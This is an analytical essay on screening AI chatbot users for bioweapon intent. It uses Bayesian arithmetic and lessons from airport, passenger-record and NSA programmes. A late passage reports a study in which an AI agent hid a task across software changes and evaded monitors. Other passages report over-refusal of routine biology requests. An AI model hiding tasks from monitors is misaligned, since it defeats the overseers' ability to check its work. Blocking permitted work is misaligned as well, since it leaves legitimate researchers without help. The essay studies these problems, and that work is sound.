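The passenger system has by far the best figures in the table, partly because its reviewers often have an easy question to answer. If a traveller shares a name with a wanted man, a date of birth may be enough to show that he is somebody else. Reviewers of AI conversations have no similar way to check why a user asked about avian influenza.

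Suppose reviewers in the billion-user example did equally well, discarding five in six of the roughly 501,000 users the classifier flags without losing any of the 990 weapons-seekers among them. About 83,500 users would remain, and one in 84 would be a weapons-seeker. That is close to the FBI's one in 83, but still far too low to justify calling the police about everyone left.

The Court of Justice called the passenger system a serious interference with privacy, but did not think the false matches made it unsuitable. It noted that the system had already identified some dangerous passengers, and said its suitability essentially depended on the human check working properly. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), the judgment also requires authorities to ensure that affected people can understand how the criteria work, so they can decide whether to go to court. A company would probably struggle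 to explain a neural network's score to a banned user in that much detail, and would probably not want to tell real attackers what led to their detection.

### Too few attacks to learn from

In *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining* (2006), IBM engineer Jeff Jonas and Jim Harper of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued that searches for unknown terrorists are likely to work poorly because terrorism is too rare for a computer to learn what comes before it. A bank can train a fraud detector on many stolen cards, which thieves tend to use in similar ways. Major terrorist attacks are years apart and planned differently, so they provide few examples, and patterns from one may not apply to the next.

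Suppose a computer has records of ten past attackers and 1,000 yes-or-no facts about everyone in the country. None of the facts has anything to do with terrorism, and each is true of half the population. The chance that a given fact is true of all ten attackers is (1/2)¹⁰, or one in 1,024. About one of the 1,000 facts will therefore fit all ten by luck, and the computer could not distinguish it from a real warning sign. With 100 past attackers, the chance for any one fact would be less than one in 10³⁰, so such coincidences would almost never happen.

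The National Research Council, part of the US National Academies, reached a similar view in *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008). It concluded that identifying terrorists automatically through data mining was neither feasible nor desirable. It saw some value in using patterns to help people decide where to direct limited investigative effort, but said that nobody should be arrested or searched on the basis of data mining results alone.

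The German court identified a different problem, which was that sleepers are by definition inconspicuous, so the police had to build their profile on vague assumptions. Earlier searches had at least looked for people who behaved unusually. More examples of sleepers would not have helped, because well-hidden sleepers would have looked like ordinary students.

European experience partly supports Jonas and Harper's argument that terrorism provides too few examples to learn from. National authorities told the Commission that they had needed to analyse past bookings to detect drug trafficking, human trafficking and money laundering, which are all common crimes with plenty of examples. But the Commission also describes a traveller whose bookings suggested that he was heading for a terrorist training camp, and who was later confirmed to belong to a violent extremist group. Experts could presumably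 write the rule that identified him because they knew where the camps were, without data on hundreds of previous visitors. The argument is strongest against a system that has to discover the pattern from examples.

AI companies don't have to wait for attacks to train biology classifiers. Anthropic, for example, generates its training text from written rules. The argument that attacks are too rare to train on therefore has little force against a classifier that looks for prohibited text. It has much more force against one that is meant to recognise weapons-seekers, because nobody has hundreds of conversations with confirmed bioweapon builders to compare with those of students, novelists and virologists.

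### Starting from a known suspect

Jonas and Harper still recommended data analysis for following links from a known suspect to other people. By August 2001, US agencies knew that two of the future hijackers, Nawaf al-Hazmi and Khalid al-Mihdhar, were in the country. Jonas and Harper argued that investigators could have used ordinary records, such as shared addresses, to connect these two men to others in the plot.

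Searching among a suspect's contacts can work much better than screening everybody, and Bayes' theorem explains why. The classifier from the billion-user example is 1,980 times more likely to flag a guilty person than an innocent one. If investigators apply it to a suspect's 100 contacts, one of whom is an accomplice, the prior odds that any given contact is guilty are 1 to 99. Multiplying by 1,980 gives odds of 20 to 1 that a flag is correct, which is a precision of about 95%, compared with one in 506 when the same classifier screened everybody.

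The advantage shrinks rapidly with each additional hop. If each of the 100 contacts knows 100 others, the second hop brings in about 10,000 people, and with one accomplice among them, precision falls to about 17%. Real phone networks can be much larger. The Project On Government Oversight calculated that the NSA's two-hop programme collected at least 484,313 phone numbers per target in 2018, though it noted that automated marketing calls probably inflate the figure. With one accomplice among that many numbers, precision would be about one in 246, not much better than when screening a billion people.

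Both NSA telephone programmes started from suspicious numbers, and the board could credit them with very little, so a known suspect is not enough. A search outward from a suspect also needs a good reason for the first suspicion and has to stop after a small number of links.

AI companies can also search this way, by looking for accounts that share a payment card, device or network address with a banned account. Anthropic found the reseller's relay partly this way. Its targeted sweep of state-linked institutions also begins with a group in which the company expects to find more cases.

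However, chatbot users don't normally contact one another through the service, so a company has fewer links to follow than a phone company does. Some of those links are misleading, because everyone on a university network may share an IP address, as may a reseller's unrelated customers. A person working alone may have no links to other suspects. The company also needs a first suspect to start from, and unless the police or another company provides one, it probably has to rely on the classifier.

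### Value that the counts miss

Defenders of these programmes say that counting confirmed terrorists understates their value. According to GantNews, FBI officials still considered Stellar Wind useful despite the 1.2%. Two of the oversight board's five members, Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook, dissented from its recommendation to end the bulk collection of phone records. Brand argued that a preventive programme should be judged over a longer period, and not only by whether it has already been the key to stopping a previously unknown attack.

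When plots are rare, a phone-records programme may catch none for years even if it can detect some. Suppose that one plot a year left traces in the records, and that the programme had a 20% chance of catching each. Over seven years it would still have about a 21% chance of catching none (0.8⁷ ≈ 0.21). A programme can also be useful without catching anybody. If a search shows that a foreign suspect has no contacts in the country, investigators can turn to something else. Some attackers may avoid phones because they expect surveillance, which makes it harder for them to organise.

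A useless programme would also catch nobody, and its managers could make the same claims for it. Successful cases are weak evidence unless somebody can check them. The Commission cited 13 case studies in support of the passenger system, including one in which a booking led the police to a man wanted for kidnapping. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, objected that the details had not been made available and that the cases therefore could not show that the system was necessary.

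The oversight board applied a more demanding test in its 2020 report by asking what new information the phone records had given the FBI. This test would expose a screening programme that had spent years repeating information from informants, foreign governments and the police while being credited with every arrest. An AI company could apply the same test to its classifier by recording whether a tip-off or another safeguard had already found each weapons-seeker the classifier identified. The company might have very few cases to examine, but even a handful would be more informative than the total number of banned accounts.

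### From phone and travel records to conversations

Conversations are in several ways better for screening than the data these governments used. A call record doesn't show what the call was about, and the German profile relied on facts such as age and religion, which are weak evidence that someone is planning a crime. People often tell a chatbot what they want and sometimes why. For example, the user who asked ChatGPT about ricin also mentioned killing his parents, which is stronger evidence of intent than a flight booking could provide.

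The German profile matched one record in 476. Even if it had caught every sleeper, it would have been at most about 476 times more likely to match a sleeper than an average person. A text classifier with 99% sensitivity and a false-positive rate of 0.05% has a likelihood ratio about four times as high, but nobody has measured its sensitivity on real weapons-seekers.

A chatbot can also refuse a request immediately, before anyone knows who the user is. A tip from the NSA prevented nothing until an FBI agent had investigated it, which took up the agent's time and intruded on someone's life. The company could run its classifier for years without identifying any weapons-seekers and still keep dangerous instructions from some of them, as long as they couldn't get the same help elsewhere. The low yields of the terrorism programmes are therefore a poor guide to blocking, but much more relevant to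 banning and reporting users.

For those decisions, AI companies face a harder problem than the governments did in at least one respect, because people trying to build biological weapons are probably much rarer than terrorists in general. If the targets were ten times rarer, a search as good as the one that produced the FBI's tips would yield about one useful tip in 820 instead of one in 83.

Innocent and guilty people are also harder to tell apart in AI conversations than in travel records. Few tourists book trips that resemble a journey to a terrorist training camp, but a careful weapons-seeker may ask the same questions as any virologist. In that respect he is like the sleepers Germany searched for. A company could try to identify him by checking his employer, his training and the materials he has ordered. Combining records in this way would probably raise precision, but the German court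 found it one of the most intrusive parts of the sleeper search, because facts that mean little separately can add up to a profile of a person's life.

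## What airport security shows about screening for rare threats

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs American airport checkpoints, has also looked for attackers who seem like everyone else. In 2003 it began testing Screening of Passengers by Observation Techniques (SPOT), a programme in which officers watched passengers for signs that they meant harm. Airports have had to work out how to keep searchers alert when they almost never find anything, and whether to check some people more than others.

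### Judging intent from behaviour

SPOT was in effect a cascade, with people in place of classifiers. Officers worked in pairs, watching the queue and chatting with some of the people in it. They had about 30 seconds to assess each passenger, according to *Aviation Security* (2010), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office. Each sign of stress, fear or deception was worth a set number of points, which the officers added up in their heads. If the total passed a threshold, they questioned the passenger further and searched him and his bags. If it passed a second threshold, or if they found something like a forged passport, they called the police.

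About two billion passengers boarded at SPOT airports between May 2004 and August 2008, and officers referred roughly one in 13,000 of them for questioning and a search. The second column of the table comes from GAO's *Aviation Security* (2013), a follow-up audit.

| | May 2004 to August 2008, all SPOT airports | Fiscal years 2011 and 2012, 49 airports |
|---|---|---|
| Referred for questioning and a search | 151,943 | About 61,000 |
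| Referred to the police | 14,104 | About 8,700 |
| Arrested | 1,083 | 365 |
| Arrests per 1,000 referrals | 7 | 6 |

In the first period, 39% of the arrests were for being in the country illegally and 19% were for outstanding warrants. SPOT officials told GAO that they didn't know whether the programme had ever led to a terrorist's arrest. By the end of fiscal year 2012, TSA had spent about $900 million on the programme and employed about 3,000 of these officers.

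GAO found that at least 16 people allegedly involved in six terrorist plots had gone through SPOT airports, on at least 23 occasions. One flew from Newark to Pakistan in August 2008 for terrorist training, as part of a plan to attack the New York subway.

These journeys are an imperfect test of SPOT's sensitivity, because officers did not cover every checkpoint all the time, and a man travelling to a training camp with nothing illegal in his bags may have had little reason to look nervous. GAO suggested that TSA study video recordings of such passengers, and noted that the recordings might show that terrorists don't generally display identifying behaviour.

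Research on lying gives little reason to expect that screeners can identify liars from their behaviour. GAO examined four reviews covering more than 400 studies and reported that people who judge from behaviour alone detect deception about 54% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. If such an observer is equally accurate with liars and truth-tellers, he is only 1.17 times as likely to suspect a liar as an honest person (54 ÷ 46). That likelihood ratio, compared with 1,980 for the classifier in the billion-user example, would raise a one-in-a-million chance of guilt to 1.17 in a million.

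The officers also applied the method inconsistently. Some made no referrals and others made up to 26 for every 160 hours of work, and at least 76 of the 2,199 officers GAO studied had no connection with any referral in two years. Of 25 officers interviewed, 21 said colleagues could interpret certain behaviours differently. Software can be more consistent because a company can apply the same classifier and threshold to everybody, but that doesn't strengthen a weak signal.

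### Whether SPOT was better than random selection

The Department of Homeland Security, TSA's parent department, commissioned a study to validate SPOT and published it in 2011. Over 11 months at 43 airports, officers screened 23,265 passengers chosen by SPOT and 71,589 supposedly chosen at random. The study counted a passenger as high-risk if, for example, he carried forged documents or the police arrested him. Depending on the outcome measured, SPOT was between 4 and 52 times more likely than random selection to pick out a high-risk passenger.

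GAO objected that the officers had not treated the two groups alike. A passenger chosen by SPOT started the second stage with enough points to pass the first threshold, while a randomly chosen passenger started with few or none. Both needed the same total before officers called the police, so the SPOT passengers were much closer to it before questioning began. The police could arrest only passengers they were called about, so this difference alone would have inflated SPOT's apparent success at finding people to arrest.

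Officers also knew how each passenger had been chosen, and may have searched less carefully when they expected to find nothing. The random sample wasn't fully random, because officers at one airport called out a number that came to mind, such as seven, and picked the seventh passenger. TSA collected 61% of the random sample but only 33% of the SPOT sample during three months of one summer, when the mix of travellers may have been different. Local managers had volunteered their airports for the study, so the results might not hold at other airports.

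GAO concluded that the study couldn't show whether SPOT worked, and recommended that TSA limit the programme's funding until it had better evidence. Homeland Security disagreed with both the analysis and the recommendation. Several behavioural signs in the department's study were statistically associated with high-risk outcomes, which gave its objection some support, but those associations came from a database that GAO had already judged unreliable.

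GAO also describes a small study of a similar programme in another country, which shows how a comparison can mislead even without these faults. Passengers chosen by officers for their behaviour were more likely to be questioned further than passengers chosen at random. But the difference disappeared when the researchers compared the officers' choices with passengers of similar physical appearance, and they attributed the original result more to profiling than to observing behaviour. A biology classifier could have a similar fault if it responded mainly to a writer's poor English or to the country he mentioned. Testers could check for this with harmless conversations that share those features.

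Even if SPOT really were 52 times better than random selection, and this advantage applied to terrorists too, it would probably have found none. Alleged plotters made 23 known journeys among the two billion boardings, or about one in 87 million. Among the people SPOT referred, the rate would be 52 times higher, or about one in 1.7 million. SPOT made only 151,943 referrals in four years, so the expected number that involved one of those journeys is about 0.09.

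SPOT's failure to find any terrorists is therefore weak evidence that officers can't recognise them, because officers referred so few passengers. To catch half of the terrorists at that level of performance, they would have had to refer nearly 1% of all passengers, or about 19 million people, instead of 152,000. TSA estimates that an average referral takes 13 minutes, so 19 million would have taken more than four million hours.

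The assumption that SPOT would find terrorists as easily as other offenders is also doubtful. GAO cites a 2008 review for the Department of Defense that warned against treating success in catching drug smugglers or people with outstanding warrants as success in catching terrorists. An AI company would make the same mistake if it judged its bioweapon screening by how many spammers and fraudsters it banned.

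### Searchers who almost never find anything

X-ray operators have a more concrete task than SPOT officers, because they look for objects such as guns and knives. But they miss a larger share of these objects when the objects are rare. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to find a tool among overlapping, semi-transparent photographs of other objects on a noisy background. Volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the displays contained one, and 30% when only one display in 100 did. They also decided much faster that no tool was present when tools were rare.

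In 2007 the group repeated the experiment with realistic X-ray images of luggage. Volunteers missed 20% of the targets when half of the bags contained a target, and 46% when one in 50 did.

Professional screeners also miss more threats when threats are rare. In *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues, 2013), TSA officers searched five sets of X-ray images for guns, knives and bombs. Threats were rare in every set except the fourth. According to Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, the officers detected a larger share of the threats in the fourth set, and the improvement carried over to the fifth, when threats were rare again.

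The best evidence from ordinary working conditions comes from medicine. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms that showed cancer and 50 that didn't to a hospital's normal work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer didn't become noticeably more common in the radiologists' caseload. Six radiologists later read all 100 together, half of them cancers, and missed a much smaller share of the cancers than radiologists had missed in everyday work.

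One explanation is that searchers require more evidence to report a threat when threats are rare. If nearly every bag is harmless, an ambiguous shape is probably harmless too, so an operator who wants to be right as often as possible should let it through. A program that flags nobody can be 99.5% accurate for the same reason. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* explains that habit also contributes in some circumstances. People get used to answering that nothing is there, and sometimes give that answer before they have finished looking.

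The rarity of each kind of threat also matters. In the smartphone game *Airport Scanner*, players search luggage for 78 kinds of illegal item, 30 of which each appear less than 0.15% of the time. Players found only 27% of these items but 92% of those that appeared more than 1% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. The data cover millions of searches, but the players were not trained officers and nothing was at stake. A reviewer of AI conversations could similarly become good at recognising requests for ricin, which are fairly common, but remain poor at recognising someone working on a pandemic virus.

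These experiments all use pictures, and people may read text differently. But in the billion-user example, only one flagged user in 506 is a weapons-seeker, so reviewers would see targets even more rarely than the laboratory subjects did. If reviewers missed 30% of the 990 weapons-seekers the classifier flagged, they would let 297 go, whereas the classifier misses only ten. With a classifier this sensitive, the company may catch far more weapons-seekers by improving its reviewers than by making the classifier more sensitive.

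### Fictional threats

Many airports try to counter this effect with threat image projection, in which software adds a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* gives three reasons for the practice. The added images make threats more frequent, give operators regular feedback that real work hardly ever provides, and let the airport measure how many threats operators miss.

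An AI company could do the same by having experts write conversations that imitate people seeking weapons and placing them among the flagged accounts. Each fake would need a plausible account history, with questions about recipes and homework, or a reviewer who checked the rest of the account would recognise it at once. The company would also have to tell the reviewer that the conversation was fake before anyone called the police.

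Measuring misses this way would take few resources. If reviewers missed 30 of 100 fakes, the company could be 95% confident that their miss rate for such cases was between about 22% and 40%. It would learn less about how often they miss real weapons-seekers, who may not write as the experts imagine.

Using fakes to keep reviewers alert could cost much more. Adding about 18 fakes per 1,000 flags would raise the share of dangerous cases from 0.2% to 2%. At that frequency, though, the volunteers in the luggage experiment still missed 46% of targets. To make half of the cases dangerous, the company would have to add about one fake for every real flag. At $50 per review, reviewing the fakes would cost another $25 million a week.

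Short bursts of practice would take far fewer resources. Wolfe's group tested seven remedies for the tendency to miss rare targets in the laboratory, including making people slow down and having two people search together. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised detection, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. These bursts also increased false alarms, which is consistent with practice mainly making people more willing to report a target. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases gave no better sensitivity than having two people screen each case.

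An airport can easily accept some extra false alarms in return for fewer misses, but the same trade could be worse for an AI company. Suppose practice cut the reviewers' miss rate from 30% to 10% but raised the share of innocent users they wrongly suspected from 1% to 2%. Each week they would identify 198 more weapons-seekers and wrongly suspect about 5,000 more innocent people, or 25 for each extra weapons-seeker.

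### Checking some people more than others

TSA does lighter checks on travellers it has vetted in advance. Applicants to its PreCheck scheme pay a fee, give their fingerprints and go through a background check. Those who pass usually get a quicker inspection and can leave their laptops in their bags, although TSA still picks some of them at random for the standard inspection. AI companies' trusted access schemes for biologists follow the same idea.

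Moving safe passengers into another queue raises the share of attackers among those who remain, but often by less than one might expect. If half of all passengers joined PreCheck and none of them was an attacker, the share of attackers in the ordinary queue would only double. For it to rise tenfold, 90% of passengers would have to join.

The opposite approach is to give the riskiest people extra checks. In *Strong Profiling Is Not Mathematically Optimal for Discovering Rare Malfeasors* (2009), William Press, a computational scientist at the University of Texas, asked how often officers should select each traveller if they knew everyone's risk exactly. He showed that selecting people in proportion to their risk, so that someone nine times as risky is checked nine times as often, finds an attacker no faster, on average, than choosing people completely at random.

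His argument assumes that officers repeatedly pick one traveller for a thorough check and don't remember whom they have already cleared. Let pᵢ be the probability that traveller i is the attacker, and qᵢ the chance that officers pick him on any given occasion. If he is the attacker, they will need 1/qᵢ checks on average to reach him. Averaging over everyone who might be the attacker gives:

expected number of checks = Σ pᵢ / qᵢ

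With n travellers, random selection sets every qᵢ to 1/n, and the sum is n. Selection in proportion to risk sets qᵢ equal to pᵢ, so every term is 1 and the sum is again n. Officers who select this way waste effort by repeatedly checking the same innocent high-risk people. The sum is smallest when shifting a little effort from one traveller to another no longer reduces it, which requires pᵢ / qᵢ² to be the same for everyone. The chance of a check should therefore be proportional to the square root of the risk.

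Suppose one of 100 travellers is an attacker. Ten travellers are high-risk, each with a 5% chance of being the attacker, and the other 90 share the remaining 50% equally. Each high-risk traveller is then nine times as likely to be the attacker as each of the others, so officers should check him three times as often.

| Method | Chance of picking each high-risk traveller | Chance of picking each other traveller | Average checks to find the attacker |
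|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1% | 1% | 100 |
| Proportional to risk | 5% | 0.56% | 100 |
| Square root of risk | 2.5% | 0.83% | 80 |

The best method is only a fifth faster than random selection. Officers who could remember whom they had cleared would do far better. They could check the ten high-risk travellers first and then the rest, and would find the attacker after 30.5 checks on average. PreCheck provides a limited record of who has been cleared, because the background check remains valid for years.

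AI companies keep records of accounts, so they can often work down a list of users and don't need Press's method. The method applies better where records are unreliable, which can happen because banned users open new accounts and people who were harmless last year may not be harmless now. Suppose that 1% of a billion users ask about advanced biology, and that this 1% includes 99% of the weapons-seekers. By the square-root rule, a company that checked users repeatedly without recording the results should still spend half of its checks on the other 99% of users.

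That would be wasteful for many purposes, but Press minimised the average time to find a particular attacker, and the rare attacker who hides in the low-risk group heavily influences that average. If the officers in the worked example had time for only ten checks, they would have a 33% chance of finding the attacker by choosing only from the high-risk travellers, and a 15% chance by using the square-root rule. But choosing only from the high-risk travellers would never find an attacker in the other group, and an attacker who learned of the policy would try to look low-risk.

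### Alarms that a search can settle

Airports tolerate false alarms mainly because they can resolve them quickly. An X-ray operator decides within seconds whether a bag looks suspicious. If it does, officers typically test the bag for traces of explosives and search it by hand, as *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* describes. If the suspicious item is a hairdryer, the passenger repacks and catches the flight.

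The operator's precision can therefore be very low without doing much harm. If only one flagged bag in 100 contained a knife and each search took five minutes, officers would spend a little over eight hours searching for each knife they found. The searches would also clear nearly all the innocent passengers, because officers searching a bag by hand almost never mistake a harmless object for a knife.

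Reading a conversation seldom gives such a clear answer about the person. If reviewers in the billion-user example recognised 70% of the weapons-seekers and wrongly suspected 1% of the innocent users, only about one suspect in eight would be guilty. The reviewers could not clear the others by finding a harmless object, as airport staff can when they find a hairdryer in a bag. For nine suspects in ten to be guilty, reviewers would have to be about 4,500 times as likely to suspect a weapons-seeker as an innocent user.

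An AI can withhold an answer without making a judgement about the user, just as airport screeners can confiscate a penknife without making one about the passenger. TSA told GAO that passengers who carry forbidden items have often forgotten they have them.

Follow-up also took little of the SPOT officers' time. The 61,000 referrals at 49 airports took about 13,000 hours over two years, at 13 minutes each. Even if two officers handled each referral, that came to about six hours a year for each of the 2,199 officers. Nearly all of the money went to watching people who turned out to be of no interest. An AI company has the reverse problem, because a classifier can screen everyone cheaply but follow-up requires people.

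SPOT's follow-up was quick, but it couldn't establish whether a passenger was a terrorist. Thirteen minutes of conversation and a search could rule out a weapon or forged passport, but not the possibility that the passenger was on his way to a training camp. In 2013 officials told GAO that air marshals had passed 50 to 60 SPOT referrals to other agencies to look for possible links to terrorism. They said those agencies rarely, if ever, informed TSA of what they found, so TSA could not say whether any of those passengers had been a terrorist.

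## What raises precision, and by how much

In the billion-user example, one flag in 506 is correct. A company can raise that share by gathering stronger evidence about each flagged user, either from a further test or from the user's history. It can also screen a group in which weapons-seekers are more common, or vet specialists so that questions from honest ones stop raising flags.

### A second test

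The classifier in the example flags 990 weapons-seekers and about 500,000 innocent users. Suppose the company runs a slower test on only these users, and it keeps 90% of the weapons-seekers and clears 99% of the innocent users. That leaves 891 weapons-seekers and about 5,000 innocent users, so precision rises from 0.2% to 15%. The second test wrongly clears 99 weapons-seekers whom the first test caught, and it can't catch the ten that the first test missed.

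The result depends heavily on the 99%, which is easy to overestimate. Suppose the second test, used alone on all billion users, would also wrongly flag 0.05% of innocent people. If its errors were independent of the first test's, it would wrongly flag only 0.05% of the 500,000, or 250 people, and precision would be 78%. If it made the same mistakes as the first test, it would flag all 500,000 again and precision would not improve. Its error rate on general traffic is the same in both cases, so the company has to measure the second test on people the first has already flagged.

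Two tests have correlated errors when a mistake by one makes the other more likely to be wrong about the same person. The usual cause is hard negatives, innocent users whose questions closely resemble a weapons-seeker's. Suppose 100,000 of the 500,000 innocent users flagged are specialists of this kind, and the other 400,000 are students, novelists and others whom a careful reader would clear at once. If the second test clears all 400,000 but none of the specialists, it removes 80% of the false flags, but precision is only 0.9%. A third test of the same text would again clear none of the specialists, and would probably miss a few more weapons-seekers.

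Some false flags can't be cleared by reading the text, so precision has a ceiling no matter how many tests the company adds. The table shows that ceiling on the generous assumption that the tests still flag all 990 weapons-seekers.

| Share of false flags that no test of the text can clear | Innocent users left | Highest possible precision |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100,000 | 1% |
| 1% | 5,000 | 17% |
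| 0.2% | 1,000 | 50% |
| 0.01% | 50 | 95% |

Anthropic's cascade provides little support for the optimistic figure. Its second stage cleared about 99% of the queries it received, but the first stage had sent it 5.5% of all traffic, most of which was presumably easy to clear. The second test in the example faces much harder cases, because it starts with the 0.05% of users who look most suspicious.

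Tests that use different evidence should make fewer of the same mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe of Claude's internal activations and a separate text classifier seemed to pick up partly different signals, and that the two together resisted attacks better than either alone. But their evidence is about attacks that get through, so it doesn't show whether the combination would wrongly flag fewer virologists.

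Anthropic's experience with Claude Fable 5, one of its most capable models, fits the division into easy and hard cases. At launch, Anthropic blocked the model from answering almost all biology requests and sent them to a weaker model, Opus 5. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), rewriting the classifier's rules and retraining it cut these diversions by about 85%. Most of the reduction was in everyday health and educational questions, such as what a blood test means. Anthropic still deliberately diverts requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5 because it treats them as dual-use research, and it says that Fable 5 isn't yet usable for professional biology research.

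Human experts may not settle the hard cases either. Kristian Andersen, a virologist at Scripps Research, told *Science* that he thought many, if not all, of the experiments in the five biology cases Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 were basic biology, according to Dnews' *Μπορεί η AI να βοηθήσει στη δημιουργία βιολογικών όπλων;*. Wain-Hobson argues in *Anthropic Park*, an essay for the campaign group Biosafety Now, that the only reason to do work like the chikungunya project today is to threaten or do harm. As a company's final reviewer, Wain-Hobson would uphold the flag on that project, but Andersen might well dismiss it.

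### Evidence from an account's history

More information about a user can do what another reading of the same message can't. If the signals are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply:

posterior odds = prior odds × LR₁ × LR₂ × LR₃ …

A flagged user in the example has odds of 1 to 505 of being a weapons-seeker. Suppose the company also finds that he hides his location, registered with a disposable email address, and bought his access from a reseller, and that each of these signs is ten times as common among flagged weapons-seekers as among flagged innocent users. If the signs are independent, his odds rise to 1,000 to 505, or a chance of about 66%.

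But these three signs often occur together. A virologist in a country that Anthropic doesn't serve may need all of them just to use Claude. If being in such a country explains all three, they count as a single sign, the odds are 10 to 505, and the chance is about 2%. The avian influenza researcher whom Anthropic banned had connected through a rented American server and used a privacy-focused email service with an automatically generated username. Anthropic also says the researcher worked in "a credible institutional context". The correct ratio for each new sign is how much more common it is among weapons-seekers than among innocent people, when both groups already show the earlier signs.

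History matters most when somebody splits a project into ordinary questions. Suppose 26% of a weapons-seeker's biology questions concern some step that could help with a weapon, compared with 20% of a virologist's. One such question is only 1.3 times as likely to come from the weapons-seeker, and no sensible threshold would flag it. Any other biology question is slightly more likely to come from the virologist (a ratio of 74% to 80%, or 0.925). After 200 questions, a typical weapons-seeker has asked 52 of the suspicious kind and a typical virologist 40. If the questions are independent, their histories give these likelihood ratios:

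weapons-seeker: 1.3⁵² × 0.925¹⁴⁸ ≈ 8

virologist: 1.3⁴⁰ × 0.925¹⁶⁰ ≈ 0.14

The odds of bioweapon intent rise eightfold for the weapons-seeker and fall about sevenfold for the virologist, although no single question would have separated them. After about 1,300 questions, the typical weapons-seeker's odds would have risen a millionfold, from one in a million to even. Some histories are that long. The avian influenza researcher, for example, exchanged thousands of messages with Claude in a few weeks.

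The calculation works only if harmless questions count in the user's favour. A system that counted only suspicious questions would multiply the virologist's odds of having bioweapon intent by 1.3⁴⁰, or about 36,000, and would eventually flag every busy virologist. The calculation also assumes that each question is independent evidence. Someone who studies one virus asks many similar questions, so 200 of them may provide no more evidence than ten independent ones.

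A combination of questions can be more revealing than each question alone. Suppose 1% of innocent biology users ask about one technique and 1% about another, while 10% of weapons-seekers ask about each. If the two were independent, one innocent user in 10,000 and one weapons-seeker in 100 would ask about both, giving a likelihood ratio of 100. But if the techniques rarely belong together in honest work, perhaps only one innocent user in a million asks about both, and the ratio is 10,000. If a common vaccine project needs both, the ratio could be close to 1. A reviewer would need to know the science to tell these cases apart.

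A check of individual messages would probably miss several of Anthropic's cases of conventional weapons work. One user in Russia was buying goods with both civilian and military uses, and his price requests, tender documents and supplier searches each looked routine. But he also had Claude write briefings to his director that described the purchases as a way around European trade controls. In another case, Anthropic linked nine accounts to a group building software for attack drones. Eight contained only ordinary freelance work, so even an account's full history could have looked innocent, and Anthropic had to connect the accounts to one another.

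Researchers have begun to test monitors on projects split across several requests. Pramod and colleagues used 582 harmful goals that earlier researchers had each broken into three to 13 requests, with a median of seven. A language model played the part of an agent carrying out the requests. The monitors that judged the agent's actions ranked a random harmful transcript above a random harmless one about 95% of the time, but were poor at locating where the harm began.

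A ranking score of 95% would not be enough for a billion users. If the scores of harmful and harmless transcripts followed two bell curves of equal width, a monitor with that ranking score would catch only about 17% of the harmful ones at a false-positive rate of 0.05%. With one weapons-seeker per million users, about one flag in 3,000 would be correct. This is only a rough estimate, because real scores may not follow bell curves and the tasks were not about biology.

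Giving a monitor more text may not be enough. Pramod and colleagues describe an experiment by Hills and colleagues (2026) in which an AI agent spread a hidden task over a series of software changes. Monitors that only received more of the history missed the task, and only a monitor that kept a running record of suspicious signs caught it. In another study they cite, mixing harmless requests with harmful ones made the goal harder to recognise, and a patient attacker could easily do that.

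A company also needs to have kept the history. Some business customers pay for zero data retention, which means the provider doesn't store their conversations, and the platform behind the chikungunya case used such a service to hide its customers' requests. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company keeps data from its Mythos models, its most capable for biology, for 30 days by default. Anthropic is also developing a system that would run automated checks on conversations that customers store on their own infrastructure. If OpenAI is right that an attacker would need weeks or months of help, a 30-day window might cover only part of the project, unless the company kept a running score after deleting the text.

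### Screening a smaller group

Prevalence has as much effect on precision as the classifier does. Suppose one million of the billion users do advanced biology, and 500 of the 1,000 weapons-seekers are among them. Prevalence in this group is one in 2,000, 500 times the rate among all users. With 99% sensitivity and a false-positive rate of 0.05%, the classifier flags 495 weapons-seekers and about 500 innocent people in the group, so precision is about 50%.

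But the false-positive rate would almost certainly be higher in this group, because its members' work involves asking about pathogens and toxins. At 5%, the classifier flags about 50,000 innocent specialists along with the 495 weapons-seekers, and precision falls to about 1%. That is only five times the original one in 506, because prevalence is 500 times higher but the false-positive rate is 100 times higher.

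A rate of 5% is plausible. In tests by Wintermute and colleagues, even the most permissive combination of model and filter refused 7% of routine biology tasks, although the researchers had deliberately filled those tasks with alarming words. Anthropic's sweep of state-linked institutions suggests that even a well-chosen group can be mostly innocent.

The fivefold gain still has some practical value. If the average false-positive rate across all users stays at 0.05%, the biology group produces about a tenth of all flags but contains half of the weapons-seekers. One flag in 102 is correct inside the group, compared with about one in 910 outside it. A company that could examine only 50,000 users should therefore start with the biology group.

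Screening only the group would miss the 500 weapons-seekers outside it. The true share of weapons-seekers outside the group could be more than half, since many people in the historical record wanted ricin or something equally crude and would not have needed advanced biology. Others could stay out of the group by describing their work as something else. Loosening the criteria for the group would bring in some of these people, but it would also bring in many more innocent people and reduce the gain in prevalence.

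If the company defines the group by the topic of the conversation, it has only added another test of the text, and that test will share some of the classifier's mistakes. A user's employer or training is better evidence because it comes from outside the conversation, but a company usually can't learn either without asking.

### Vetting the specialists

In a trusted access scheme, a biologist or her institution proves who she is and what she works on, and the company then gives her a model with fewer restrictions. After its five biology cases, Anthropic concluded that advanced biology needs such schemes, because a classifier alone "cannot simultaneously enable benefit and prevent harm". It wants to use information about accounts and institutions to establish who is legitimate, while keeping filters for the most dangerous content.

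The company had selected those cases itself, but the arithmetic of hard negatives supports the same conclusion. If two people send the same text, a screener can tell them apart when an employer confirms that one of them works in a vaccine laboratory.

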